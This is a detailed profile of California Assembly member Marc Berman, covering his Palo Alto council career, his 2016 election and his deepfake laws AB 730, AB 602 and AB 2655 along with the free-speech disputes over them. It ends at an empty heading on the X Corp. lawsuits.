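# Marc Berman: from the Palo Alto City Council to writing California's deepfake and AI laws

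## Legal career, Palo Alto City Council and the 2016 Assembly election

Marc Berman is a lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented part of Silicon Valley in the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature, since December 2016. People who follow AI policy mostly know him for his work on deepfakes, which are images, audio or video, usually made with AI, that convincingly show a person saying or doing something they did not. In 2019 he wrote one of the first American laws against deceptive deepfakes of political candidates. He has since written bills on the duties of online platforms, AI-generated child abuse material and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

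These bills are a small part of his output. According to the California State Assembly's *Biography* of Berman, he sent 107 bills to the governor in his first nine years, and 103 became law. The bills covered subjects from mail voting and college transfers to leaf blowers and puppy mills. Still, the entry *Marc Berman* in JoinCalifornia, an online archive of state elections, describes only one of his laws, a 2024 act on election deepfakes.

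### Education and legal work

Berman, born in 1980, grew up in Palo Alto. After a year at Emory University, he transferred to Georgetown University, where he earned a degree in political science in 2002. The Almanac's *Campaigning for the Capitol* (2016), a set of candidate profiles in a local newspaper, describes his college summers. In the first, he answered phones and helped constituents in the office of Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from the area. In the second, he worked on Mike Honda's first campaign for Congress. He spent the third as an analyst in the Civil Rights Division of the US Justice Department, reviewing applications from states that needed federal approval under the Voting Rights Act to change polling places.

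Berman then worked on four Democratic campaigns between 2002 and 2004, according to Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles candidates' records. Two were for South Dakota senators: Tim Johnson, who narrowly beat John Thune in 2002, and Tom Daschle, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, who lost to Thune in 2004. After Daschle's loss, Berman went to law school at the University of Southern California and graduated in 2008.

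He practised corporate law at Latham & Watkins, a large international firm, from 2008 to 2011, and at Merino Yebri, a Los Angeles firm, from 2012 to 2014. He also took unpaid cases. According to the California State Assembly, he successfully represented clients seeking protection under the federal Violence Against Women Act and clients seeking asylum from political persecution in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

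In 2014 he left legal practice to become development director, in effect chief fundraiser, of the Silicon Valley Education Foundation, a nonprofit that works to widen access to science and mathematics teaching in the Bay Area's public schools. He resigned about a year later, in the autumn of 2015, to concentrate on the city council and his run for the Assembly.

### Palo Alto City Council, 2013 to 2016

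Berman entered the 2010 race for an open Assembly seat before he had served on a city council. He withdrew and endorsed Josh Becker, who lost to Rich Gordon. By Berman's account, Gordon met him soon after the election and advised him to get involved locally. Berman joined a citizens' committee that oversaw a water-district tax, and then Palo Alto's Infrastructure Blue Ribbon Commission, whose 17 residents surveyed what the city needed to repair and recommended ways to pay for it.

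Berman made the commission's subject his campaign platform. According to his campaign website, quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Palo Alto attorney seeks seat on City Council* (2012), most of the city's structures dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and forecasts showed tens of millions of dollars of debt over the coming decade. Six people ran for four seats that November, and Berman won the last one, about 4,000 votes ahead of the fifth-placed candidate, according to Palo Alto Online's *Kniss, Schmid, Burt, Berman win council election* (2012).

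He sat on the council's Infrastructure Committee, which agreed in August 2013 that a new police station and the fire stations should be the top priorities, according to Palo Alto Online's *Palo Alto weights tax increases for infrastructure fixes* (2013). In 2014, voters passed Measure B, a hotel tax increase that was part of the funding plan. In the arguments reproduced in Ballotpedia's *City of Palo Alto Hotel Tax, Measure B (November 2014)*, supporters cited the council's unanimous backing, while the chair of the Chamber of Commerce and other business figures replied that the tax would put Palo Alto at a competitive disadvantage. Because the whole council backed the measure, it is hard to credit any one member with it, though Berman had been working on infrastructure since before his election.

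In *Marc Berman sets sights on Sacramento*, Sheyner (2015) noted that Berman had chaired the Finance Committee and described his approach as moderate and "decidedly non-ideological". He also cast a swing vote to ask voters whether to cut the council from nine seats to seven.

The council was more deeply divided over growth. One camp, which local reporters called the residentialists, wanted slower development. Berman usually voted with the other, which was more willing to accept new buildings. In June 2013 the council unanimously rezoned a site of about two and a half acres on Maybell Avenue for 60 apartments for low-income seniors and 12 single-family houses, whose sale would help pay for the apartments. Neighbours objected that the plan was too dense for a busy school route. In Palo Alto Online's *Contentious Maybell development wins approval* (2013), Berman said "this end result is as good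 as it can get" and argued that if the council refused, the nonprofit owner could sell to a private developer, who would build for maximum profit. The existing zoning already allowed 34 homes.

Voters overturned the rezoning that November by 6,437 votes to 5,036, according to Palo Alto Online's *Voters shoot down Maybell development* (2013). A month later Berman wished the nonprofit luck in finding another site for affordable housing.

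The council's next fight was over office buildings. In 2015 all its members endorsed a limit of 50,000 square feet a year on new office and research space in three commercial districts. Growth in those districts had exceeded that figure in six of the years since 2001, including the two most recent, according to the City of Palo Alto's *Ordinance 5357* (2015). Palo Alto Online's *City struggles to reach consensus on office cap* (2015) reported that members then deadlocked 4–4 on whether to exempt areas for which the city was drawing up its own land-use plans. Berman supported the exemption. He called the cap a "blunt tool" and said that Palo Alto and Silicon Valley lacked housing. He argued that the city could use the cap to its advantage by exempting projects that included homes and dealt with their own traffic. Eric Filseth, who opposed the exemption, replied that if the city approved 30,000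 square feet on an exempt site, the real cap would be 80,000.

Berman also wanted to exempt projects that had spent more than a year in the city's approval process. He partly succeeded in September, when he joined a bare majority of five that gave pending projects priority, as Palo Alto Online's *Palo Alto sets a cap on new office space* (2015) reported.

Berman's record on development was mixed. Palo Altans for Sensible Zoning, a slow-growth citizens' group, gave him a score of 56 percent in early 2014, and only two members, both avowed residentialists, scored higher. In 2013, he was one of two members who voted against a ban on living in vehicles, a position he told The Almanac "started with my gut". The council later repealed the ban.

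The local coverage of Berman's council years includes one piece of technology policy, which another member, Cory Wolbach, led. In April 2016, near the end of Berman's time on the council, Wolbach wrote a memo, also signed by Berman and two other members, asking the city to draft an ordinance on surveillance technology. Palo Alto's police already used body cameras, a licence-plate reader and patrol cars with five cameras each. Nearby, San Jose's police had caused an outcry by buying a drone without telling the public, and Santa Clara County had dropped the purchase of a Stingray, a device that intercepts phone data by imitating a cell tower. In the memo, the four members warned of misuse of data, chilled speech and new uses of equipment without the council's oversight. The council voted 7–0 to send the idea to committee. Palo Alto Online's *Policing surveillance in Palo Alto* (2016) quotes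 Berman's argument that it is best to "have a policy in place before you have a problem". It also reports that ten months earlier the council had approved a budget with $95,000 for body cameras, and that nobody had raised the subject when the full council voted.

Berman had left the council by the time a committee backed a draft of the ordinance in June 2017. The council adopted the law in 2018. *Palo Alto Municipal Code Chapter 2.30* (2018) requires council approval for new surveillance technology contracts of any size, as well as for related grant applications and donations.

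None of this amounts to an early interest in AI. The memo dealt with what a city government may buy and how it must account for it, whereas Berman's later bills deal mostly with what private people and companies make and publish. At the 2017 committee meeting, the city manager, James Keene, mentioned AI only in passing, while arguing that private devices were more worrying than the city's. "And we haven't even started talking about artificial intelligence," he said, as quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Proposed law zooms in on surveillance technology* (2017). The education foundation is also little evidence of an interest in AI, since it focused on who gets to learn science and mathematics.

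### The 2016 Assembly race

In January 2015, Berman announced that he would run for the Assembly seat that term limits would force Gordon to leave in 2016. He had raised more than $60,000 in the last two weeks of December. Eight candidates ran, five of them sitting city council members. The most important of the other three was Vicki Veenker, a patent attorney who had never run for office.

California puts all candidates on one primary ballot, whatever their party, and the top two go on to the general election. Ballotpedia's *Marc Berman* reproduces the California Secretary of State's count of the June primary:

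| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Berman | Democratic | 30,649 | 28.2% |
| Vicki Veenker | Democratic | 24,201 | 22.2% |
| Peter Ohtaki | Republican | 21,525 | 19.8% |
| Barry Chang | Democratic | 11,890 | 10.9% |
| Mike Kasperzak | Democratic | 11,343 | 10.4% |
| John Inks | Libertarian | 4,546 | 4.2% |
| Jay Cabrera | None | 2,603 | 2.4% |
| Seelam Reddy | Democratic | 2,102 | 1.9% |

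Veenker finished fewer than 2,700 votes ahead of Ohtaki. If Ohtaki had passed her, Berman would have faced a Republican in a heavily Democratic district rather than another moderate Democratic lawyer from Palo Alto.

The Democratic establishment split between Berman and Veenker. The Almanac's *Assembly race splits Democratic establishment* (2016) listed Gordon and Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, among Berman's supporters, along with the state firefighters' union and Equality California, a gay-rights group. Veenker had the support of the Sierra Club, the California Teachers Association, county supervisor Joe Simitian and two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, for whom Berman had once answered phones. The state party made no endorsement. Palo Alto's council divided four to four, with Berman counted among his own supporters. The Mountain View Voice had already endorsed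 Veenker for the primary in *Veenker for District 24 Assembly seat* (2016).

Berman and Veenker agreed more than they differed on policy. Both wanted more money for schools and a modernised Caltrain, the commuter railway, and both had doubts about the state's high-speed rail project as it stood. Their clearest disagreement was over teachers. Berman supported a proposal to make public school teachers wait three years for tenure instead of two. Veenker called the number of years a "red herring" and wanted a simpler way to dismiss ineffective teachers that still protected the rest from arbitrary firing.

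EdVoice, an outside group that campaigns for changes to public education, spent more than $800,000 supporting Berman, more than the $690,000 his own campaign had raised that year by late October. Veenker's campaign had raised $559,208. The state's realtors also spent heavily for Berman, and Mountain View Voice's *Labor groups boost Berman, Veenker in state Assembly bids* (2016) traced other mailers supporting him to the California Dental Association. During the primary, a mailer attacking Veenker drew a charge of sexism. Berman said his campaign had nothing to do with it and that negative attacks had no place in the race.

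The campaign grew rougher in the autumn. A Veenker advertisement reminded voters that Berman had recused himself from Palo Alto's 2013 decision on banning single-use plastic bags because he had invested in a bag manufacturer. Berman objected that the advertisement did not mention that the company, which his father had co-founded, made reusable bags and supported the statewide measure against disposable ones. He told supporters that his opponent was using "Trump tactics", and she took offence.

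Technology was barely an issue in the campaign. Before the primary, The Almanac asked the eight candidates about high-speed rail, marijuana, affordable housing, transport, water tunnels and climate change. In November Berman won by 92,419 votes to 77,362, or 54.4 percent to 45.6, and he took office on December 5, 2016.

### The district and the work of the Assembly

At the time, the 24th District included the campuses of Google, Facebook and Hewlett-Packard. It covered Menlo Park, Palo Alto, Mountain View, Sunnyvale, the wealthy suburbs around them and the poorer city of East Palo Alto, and it extended over the hills to part of the San Mateo County coast. Any bill Berman writes about technology companies therefore concerns some of the largest employers among his constituents.

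An independent commission redrew the state's districts in December 2021, and Berman's seat became District 23 starting with the 2022 elections. It still covers southern San Mateo County and northern Santa Clara County. District 23 had previously been a Republican seat around Fresno, so its older results come from different voters. Berman beat Republicans with more than 73 percent of the vote in 2018, 2020 and 2022. His margin shrank in 2024, when he took 59.8 percent against Lydia Kou, a Democrat on the Palo Alto council who campaigned against the state housing laws he supported. He was on the ballot again in November 2026.

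The Assembly has 80 members, who serve two-year terms. The legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and is responsible for getting it through both the Assembly and the Senate by finding votes, answering objections and deciding which amendments to accept. If both houses pass the bill, the governor signs or vetoes it. Before then, it goes to policy committees, which specialise by subject and can change or stop it. A committee's chair runs the hearings and oversees the staff who write the analyses members read before voting, so a chair has influence over other people's bills as well as their own. Berman has chaired two policy committees, first on elections and later on business and professions.

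Two more terms matter for reading his bills. In a gut and amend, legislators replace the entire text of a pending bill with text on a new subject but keep the bill's number. This lets an author take up a new issue late in the year, but early versions of the bill may be unrelated to the final law. A sunset date is when a law expires unless the legislature extends it.

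## Chairing the Elections Committee and writing the 2019 deepfake law

### Elections chair, 2017 to 2021

In January 2017, Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon put Berman on five committees, including elections and privacy, according to the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *Berman Appointed to Assembly Committees Key to Bay Area* (2017). On April 16, a little over four months after Berman took office, Rendon made him chair of the Committee on Elections and Redistricting in place of Evan Low, another Silicon Valley Democrat, according to the Office of Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon's *Speaker Rendon Announces Assembly Committee Changes* (2017). Berman said he wanted more participation in campaigns and fuller disclosure of political donations, but did not mention technology.

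In November 2021 Rendon moved Berman from the elections committee to the chair of Business and Professions, which oversees the licensing of doctors and many other occupations. Berman again replaced Low, who reportedly got no explanation for his removal, according to CHEAC's *Rendon Announces Assembly Committee Chair Changes*. Isaac Bryan took over the elections committee on December 27, according to the Office of Assemblymember Isaac G. Bryan's *Assemblymember Isaac G. Bryan Appointed by Speaker Rendon as the Chair* (2021). Berman had therefore led it for a little over four and a half years, though his official biography says he held the post for his first five years in the Assembly.

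The California State Assembly lists permanent voting by mail and the ballot-tracking service Where's My Ballot among the measures he championed. He also wrote AB 3075, a 2018 bill that created an Office of Elections Cybersecurity under California's Secretary of State. The office helps counties guard against hacking and is responsible for countering false online information about how to vote, according to CalMatters.

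### How deepfakes reached Berman

On March 7, 2018, Berman co-chaired a joint hearing of the Assembly and Senate elections committees on election cybersecurity. The hearing followed Russia's attempt to influence the 2016 presidential election. Most of it dealt with protecting election systems, but Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official then at Stanford, ended his testimony with a warning about fake video. In *Andrew Grotto Testimony on "Cybersecurity and California Elections"*, Grotto (2018) predicted that people would soon find it virtually impossible to tell a fake video from a real one. He said there was "no technological or regulatory silver bullet" and, rather than ask for a new law, urged candidates to agree among themselves not to make or spread such videos.

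Berman traced his interest in the subject to a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, which BuzzFeed and the filmmaker Jordan Peele released about a month after the hearing to show what the technology could do. In a CalMatters article carried by Local News Matters, Berman said he realised at once that it "plays right into the hands" of people trying to influence elections as they had in 2016. The elections committee's staff later cited Grotto's testimony as background to the deepfake bill, but Berman did not mention it in his press releases.

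Berman introduced his first deepfake bill, AB 602, in February 2019. It would have made creating or distributing a malicious deepfake of anyone a misdemeanour, with up to a year in jail and a $2,000 fine. Harassment of women was the most immediate concern, but Berman also named "manipulating elections" among the dangers (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, *Berman Introduces Bill to Prevent Spread of Malicious Deepfakes*, 2019).

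Three months later, a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread across social media. Someone had slowed a real speech, without using AI, so that she seemed drunk. Berman announced his election bill, AB 730, about a month afterwards and cited the clip. Courthouse News Service's *California Senate Approves Anti-Deepfake Bill Despite Free Speech Concerns* (2019) described the clip as the bill's inspiration, but AB 602 shows that he was already concerned about fake election videos. In July he told senators, "Shame on us if we wait until 2021 to deal with this."

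### AB 730 in the legislature

AB 730 began as a voter registration bill that would have kept confidential the forms of people who had preregistered to vote but were not yet registered. It passed the Assembly with no votes against. On June 24, 2019, Berman announced a gut and amend to replace the bill's contents with rules on deceptive media. The Senate entered the new text the next day.

This history makes the bill's voting record misleading at first glance. The table uses the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA AB730* (2019).

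| Date in 2019 | Body | Ayes–noes | Subject at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Assembly elections committee | 7–0 | Voter preregistration |
| May 9 | Full Assembly | 76–0 | Voter preregistration |
| July 2 | Senate elections committee | 3–1 | Deceptive media |
| July 9 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 6–2 | Deceptive media |
| September 13 | Full Senate | 29–7 | Deceptive media |
| September 13 | Assembly elections committee | 6–0 | Deceptive media |
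| September 13 | Full Assembly | 67–4 | Deceptive media |

The Assembly thus dealt with the deepfake version in a single day, and the Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting, which Berman chaired, was the only Assembly committee to review it. Its staff did set out the opponents' case at length in *AB 730* (2019), an analysis of the final text.

Berman narrowed the bill over the summer. The June version covered any manipulated recording that a reasonable observer would think was an authentic record of a candidate, and it let any registered voter ask a court to stop its distribution, according to the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *Berman Introduces Legislation to Combat Nefarious ‘Deepfakes,’ Protect Election Integrity*. The final version requires the alteration to change the meaning substantially and lets only the candidate sue. Broadcasters also won an exemption for stations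 that are paid to air such material. Their lobbyist had told the Senate elections committee that stations cannot legally refuse candidates' advertisements and might have to stop running all state and local ones, according to Courthouse News Service's *Bill to Fight ‘Deepfake’ Videos Advances in California, Despite Free-Speech Fears*.

No group spoke in favour of the bill at that first hearing, and by September the only organisation registered in support was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The bill still passed easily, with votes from both parties. Many of the legislators voting on it could expect to run for office again and might one day benefit from the right to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 3, 2019. It took effect on January 1, 2020, and was set to expire on January 1, 2023.

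### What the law prohibits

AB 730 replaced a 1998 law on doctored campaign photographs, which the legislature had passed after a candidate in Illinois pasted his face into a picture of a bill signing. The new text, section 20010 of the Elections Code, covers images, audio and video, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. As reproduced by FindLaw, it requires a candidate who sues to establish four things:

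- The defendant distributed the material within 60 days of an election in which the candidate was on the ballot.
- It was "materially deceptive audio or visual media". This means that someone had intentionally manipulated it so that a reasonable person would wrongly think it authentic and would also get a fundamentally different impression from the one the original would give.
- The defendant acted with actual malice. Despite the name, this legal term has nothing to do with spite. It means knowing that something is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is.
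- The defendant meant either to damage the candidate's reputation or to trick someone into voting for or against the candidate.

The candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of "more likely than not". If the candidate wins, the court can order the defendant to stop distributing the material and award damages. These cases take priority on the court's calendar. The court can also make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, so a weak claim could be expensive for the candidate. The law carries no criminal penalties, although Berman told a committee in 2026 that it "makes it a crime" to spread such material, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections* (2026).

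The same material is lawful if it carries the label "This video has been manipulated", with "image" or "audio" in place of "video" where needed. On a video, the words must stay on screen throughout, at least as large as any other text. A speaker must read the label at the beginning and end of an audio recording, and every two minutes if the recording is longer than that.

Satire and parody are exempt. News broadcasts may show a fake if they make clear that its authenticity is in question, and newspapers and news sites may publish one if they say it does not accurately represent the candidate.

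The law also does not change Section 230, the federal provision under which the provider or user of an online service does not count as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, so under AB 730 a candidate can sue the person who made and posted a fake but will usually have no claim against the site hosting it.

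### A slowed video, 30 days before an election

Suppose a political opponent slows a video of a real speech by an Assembly candidate until she sounds drunk, then posts it on social media without a label 30 days before the election, within the 60-day window. Viewers would think the video was authentic and get a very different impression of her than the original gives. The opponent edited the video himself, so he knows it is false. If she can also prove that he meant to damage her reputation or mislead voters, she can seek a court order and damages. She probably has no case against a supporter who reposts the clip believing it is real, unless he recklessly ignored signs that it was fake.

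Suppose the opponent adds "This video has been manipulated" in large letters throughout the clip. He has complied with the law, even if his motive is the same and some viewers ignore the words. A vaguer warning would not be enough. In 2018, a Belgian party released a fake video in which Trump urged Belgians to leave the international climate agreement. The fake Trump admitted near the end that the video was fake, but the party left those words out of the Flemish subtitles. An admission like that would not count as a label under AB 730.

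If a comedian uses the slowed speech in an obvious sketch, the parody exemption applies and no label is necessary. The sketch would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because a reasonable viewer would not think it authentic. The case is more difficult if an opponent posts the clip with no sign of a joke and calls it parody once the candidate sues. The statute does not define parody, so a judge would have to decide.

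The law would not have applied to the Pelosi video itself, because the video appeared in May 2019, long before she was next on the ballot.

### The First Amendment dispute

The First Amendment protects even some false statements, and courts are especially wary of laws that restrict political speech. Such a law generally has to be narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than necessary to serve an overriding public interest. Both sides agreed that honest elections are such an interest, but they disagreed about whether the deepfake law was narrowly tailored.

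Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, wrote in support of an earlier version of the bill. He argued that free speech exists to let ideas compete, and that a video of a candidate saying things she never said contributes nothing to that competition. The law already punishes some lies, such as perjury and false advertising, and Chemerinsky relied most on the example of defamation. The Supreme Court has held that defamatory speech about public figures loses its protection when the speaker acts with actual malice, and AB 730 uses the same test.

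The California News Publishers Association responded by citing *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, a 2016 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. Like AB 730, the Ohio law applied only if the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. The court struck it down partly because nothing guaranteed a ruling before election day. The association said AB 730 had the same flaw, and that awarding damages after an election would not make the election fairer.

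The Ohio case weakens Chemerinsky's argument because it shows that an actual malice test may not be enough to save a law against election lies. His comparison with defamation is also incomplete, since AB 730 covers fakes that deceive voters without harming anyone's reputation. But the Ohio ruling does not bind California courts, and Ohio's law covered false statements of every kind. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, thought Berman's focus on recordings might make the bill easier to defend. He said people can argue endlessly over whether a claim about taxes is true, but someone who alters a video usually knows what is real.

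The timing objection is harder to answer. AB 730 gives these cases priority in court but sets no deadline for a decision, so a court may well rule too late on a fake posted three days before the election.

The American Civil Liberties Union of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three media associations, including the publishers, raised further objections in EFF's *Senate Floor Alert* (2019). They wrote that the bill was "least likely to apply where voters are most likely to encounter deepfakes". They said federal law, which overrides conflicting state law, would keep the bill from reaching fakes on social media and many political advertisements on television. This was largely right about platforms and stations but too sweeping overall, because a person who posts a fake, or a campaign that pays to broadcast one, can still be sued.

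The coalition also warned that politicians could use a pending lawsuit to cast doubt on genuine recordings. Berman had raised a similar worry in support of the bill when he spoke of the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss real footage as fake.

Critics had doubts about the label, too. The publishers' lawyer said campaigns might put it on every attack advertisement to avoid lawsuits. Danielle Citron, a law professor at Boston University, told the AP that it might not work because people instinctively trust what they see and hear (*California Lawmaker Proposes Ban On 'Deep Fake' Videos*). After the bill passed, the ACLU asked Newsom to veto it. The ACLU argued that labels would have to be nearly universal because manipulation is so hard to detect (Proctor, 2019, *On the Frontier of the 2020 Election Season, California Legislates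 Deepfakes*). The actual malice test makes such widespread labeling less likely, since an honest mistake does not violate the law, but a cautious campaign might still add a label to avoid a trial.

Berman acknowledged in July that the bill as then drafted raised "significant First Amendment concerns", but said he had not seen a court decide that the First Amendment lets anyone "literally put their words into my mouth". That argument fits deepfakes well, but it fits less well an example from Louis Tompros, a lawyer and Harvard lecturer, who asked about a real five-second clip that makes a careful ten-minute speech sound extreme. The final text does not say whether such cutting counts as manipulation.

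### Was it the first such law?

Texas's deepfake law, SB 751, took effect on September 1, 2019, a month before Newsom signed AB 730 and four months before the California law came into force. The Texas law makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, according to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019). The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

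California's law is broader in some ways. It covers still images and audio as well as video, applies for twice as long before an election, and applies to people who knowingly spread a fake someone else made. But it is milder, because it is purely civil and allows any fake that carries the right label.

AB 730 was one of the first state laws on election deepfakes, but it came after Texas's, which Berman's office mentioned when it announced the signing of AB 730. Berman later used the phrase "first-in-the-nation" to describe AB 2655, his 2024 bill on the duties of large platforms (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, 2024).

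### AB 602 and sexual deepfakes

Newsom signed AB 602 on the same day. Berman was its author, though Senator Connie Leyva had introduced a similar bill that failed. AB 602 had begun as a criminal ban on all malicious deepfakes, but by then it had become a right to sue over sexual ones. The first draft covered recordings likely to "embarrass" their subject. A lawyer quoted in *Assembly pens bill aimed at face-swapping videos* (Crighton, 2019) said the law had no accepted standard for embarrassment, and she expected free-speech objections to criminalising the mere creation of a deepfake.

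The final law lets people sue if someone publishes realistic, sexually explicit material that falsely shows them naked or having sex. A person who made the material is liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the subject had not consented, while a person who only passed it on must actually have known. Victims can claim their losses or choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019). Malice here involves an intent to cause harm, or despicable conduct in knowing disregard of the victim's rights, unlike "actual malice" in AB 730.

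The two laws also differ on labels. The election law exempts deepfakes that are labelled as manipulated, but under AB 602 a notice saying that the subject took no part is no defence. The difference makes sense because an election deepfake does harm mainly by deceiving voters, whereas a sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake.

AB 602 passed more easily. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored it, and no group registered opposition. It also addressed the more common problem. The cybersecurity firm Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

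### The 2022 extension and the absence of lawsuits

Berman's AB 972 extended the election law by four years, to January 1, 2027, without changing its rules. This time the bill had no known opposition. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2022.

By then the law had been in force through several elections. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 972* (2022), legislative staff reported that they knew of no case brought under AB 730 and no lawsuit challenging it. The one possible effect they found was that Impressions, an app for making celebrity deepfakes, removed Trump from its list in September 2020, citing AB 730 as one reason. Otherwise they had "scant evidence" that the law had either deterred deepfakes, as its supporters hoped, or chilled legitimate speech, as its opponents feared. They concluded that keeping the law for another four years was unlikely to do much harm.

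There is still no known lawsuit under section 20010. The same committee cited none in June 2026, when it analysed AB 686, Berman's bill to extend the law again. The reason is unclear. The law may have deterred people, or few may have tried to deceive Californians in this way. Candidates may also have decided that suing in the last weeks of a campaign was not worth the trouble, given the demanding standard of proof and the possibility of an anonymous defendant.

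## Bills on generative AI in 2024 and the court rulings of 2025

### Why Berman returned to deepfakes

In 2019, making a convincing fake still took time, money and technical skill. By 2024, anyone with a phone could make one from a short text prompt using free or cheap generative AI, which creates new text, images, audio and video. *Political advertisements* (2024), an analysis of another member's bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed recent cases. In January 2024, between 5,000 and 20,000 people in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The analysis acknowledged that it was unclear how many people stayed home because of the calls. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. He lost,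 and the analysis said the recording "influenced" the election, but his defeat alone does not show that.

AB 730 had also required little of platforms, and the person who spread a fake might be anonymous or abroad. Berman responded with AB 2655, the Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act, which put duties on platforms. In a statement included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), he said he wanted to restrict deceptive content "before it has the chance to deceive voters".

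### What AB 2655 required

Newsom signed AB 2655 on September 17, 2024. It covered social media, video-sharing sites, search engines and advertising networks that had at least a million Californian users in the previous 12 months. One of the companies covered was Elon Musk's X Corp., whose *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) goes through the enacted text section by section.

AB 2655 covered "materially deceptive content", meaning audio or visual media digitally created or modified so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. Under AB 730, a fake also had to give a fundamentally different impression from the original. That test suits a doctored recording better than a fully AI-generated video, which has no original. AB 2655 omitted the test but exempted minor edits that did not significantly change the meaning.

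Platforms had to remove some of this content and label the rest:

| | Remove | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Harmful fakes of candidates, elections officials and elected officials | The same fakes outside the removal period, and other deceptive content in political advertisements and election communications |
| Period | From 120 days before an election through election day | From six months before an election through election day |
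| Extension for certain content | 60 days after the election | 60 days after the election |
| Deadline | 72 hours after a report | 72 hours after a report |

A fake of a candidate counted as harmful if it was reasonably likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. A fake of an official counted as harmful if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. Satire and parody were exempt, and candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves.

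The system depended on reports from the public. Each platform had to give Californians an easy way to flag content and tell them within 36 hours what it had done in response. It had to act only if it knew that the content met the law's definition, or recklessly disregarded whether it did. After removing a fake, it also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify identical or very similar copies, and remove any it discovered or learned about.

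Candidates, elected officials and elections officials could sue if they had reported content and the platform missed a deadline or gave an answer they disagreed with. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue too. They could all seek a court order making the platform comply, but not damages. The law did not let anyone sue over a wrongly removed post, so a cautious company had a reason to remove too much.

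In the earlier example, a slowed video of an Assembly candidate is posted 30 days before the election. Under AB 730, she has to find and sue the opponent who made it. Under AB 2655, any Californian could have reported the video, and the platform would have had three days to take it down. If the platform refused, she could have asked a judge to order its removal without learning who had posted it. If the video had appeared five months before the election, the platform would only have had to label it.

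### Support, opposition and early warnings

In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes or champions it. The sponsor of AB 2655 was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). CITED argued that the bill covered only provably false content at peak election times and did not require platforms to judge controversial opinions. It also said the companies already had the necessary tools and faced similar requirements under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The League of Women Voters of California and several unions supported the bill.

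Opponents included the ACLU's California lobbying arm, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the state Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations such as NetChoice and TechNet. The trade associations said that tools for detecting manipulated media were imperfect and that platforms lacked the expertise to decide what was accurate. They also objected that the bill targeted platforms rather than the people who set out to deceive voters.

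Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, asked how any company could know what every candidate had said and where each had been. It feared that false or malicious reports would lead platforms to remove genuine material. The group had, however, supported an early version of AB 2355, Wendy Carrillo's bill to require labels on political advertisements made with AI, because advertisers could comply without relying on detection technology.

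Before the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on July 2, Berman agreed to several changes. The June text would have made platforms liable if they "should know" that content was deceptive, and he accepted a stricter test that required knowledge or recklessness. He also dropped a five-year storage requirement and wording that might have made platforms scan private messages.

Section 230 was the more serious problem. Berman removed a provision that let winning plaintiffs recover legal fees, leaving court orders as the only remedy, and supporters hoped this would avoid a conflict with the federal law. The committee's staff thought it would help but still expected a challenge. They noted that in 2018 the California Supreme Court had applied Section 230 to court orders as well as damages, though they did not consider the question settled nationally. In April, staff of the Assembly's privacy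 committee had been blunter, writing of Carrillo's bill that Section 230 "still immunizes" platforms from such orders. Berman therefore knew of the main legal risk well before Newsom signed his bill.

### Gail Pellerin's AB 2839

On the same day, Newsom signed another election deepfake bill, AB 2839, by Gail Pellerin, a Democratic Assembly member from Santa Cruz. The two laws are easy to confuse because they used nearly the same definition of deceptive content and the same plaintiffs challenged both. Berman's law governed how platforms handled their users' posts, while Pellerin's restricted the people and groups who distributed the fakes.

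In that respect AB 2839 was closer to AB 730, but it was much broader. It applied for 120 days before an election instead of 60, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. It also covered fakes of elections officials, voting machines and ballots, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2024). Anyone who received a fake could sue for damages, whereas AB 730 gives that right only to the candidate. Like AB 730, it required actual malice.

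The June version exempted satire and parody. The final law required satirists to add a label saying that the material had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. The label had to follow the same size rule as AB 730's.

### The Kohls and X Corp. lawsuits

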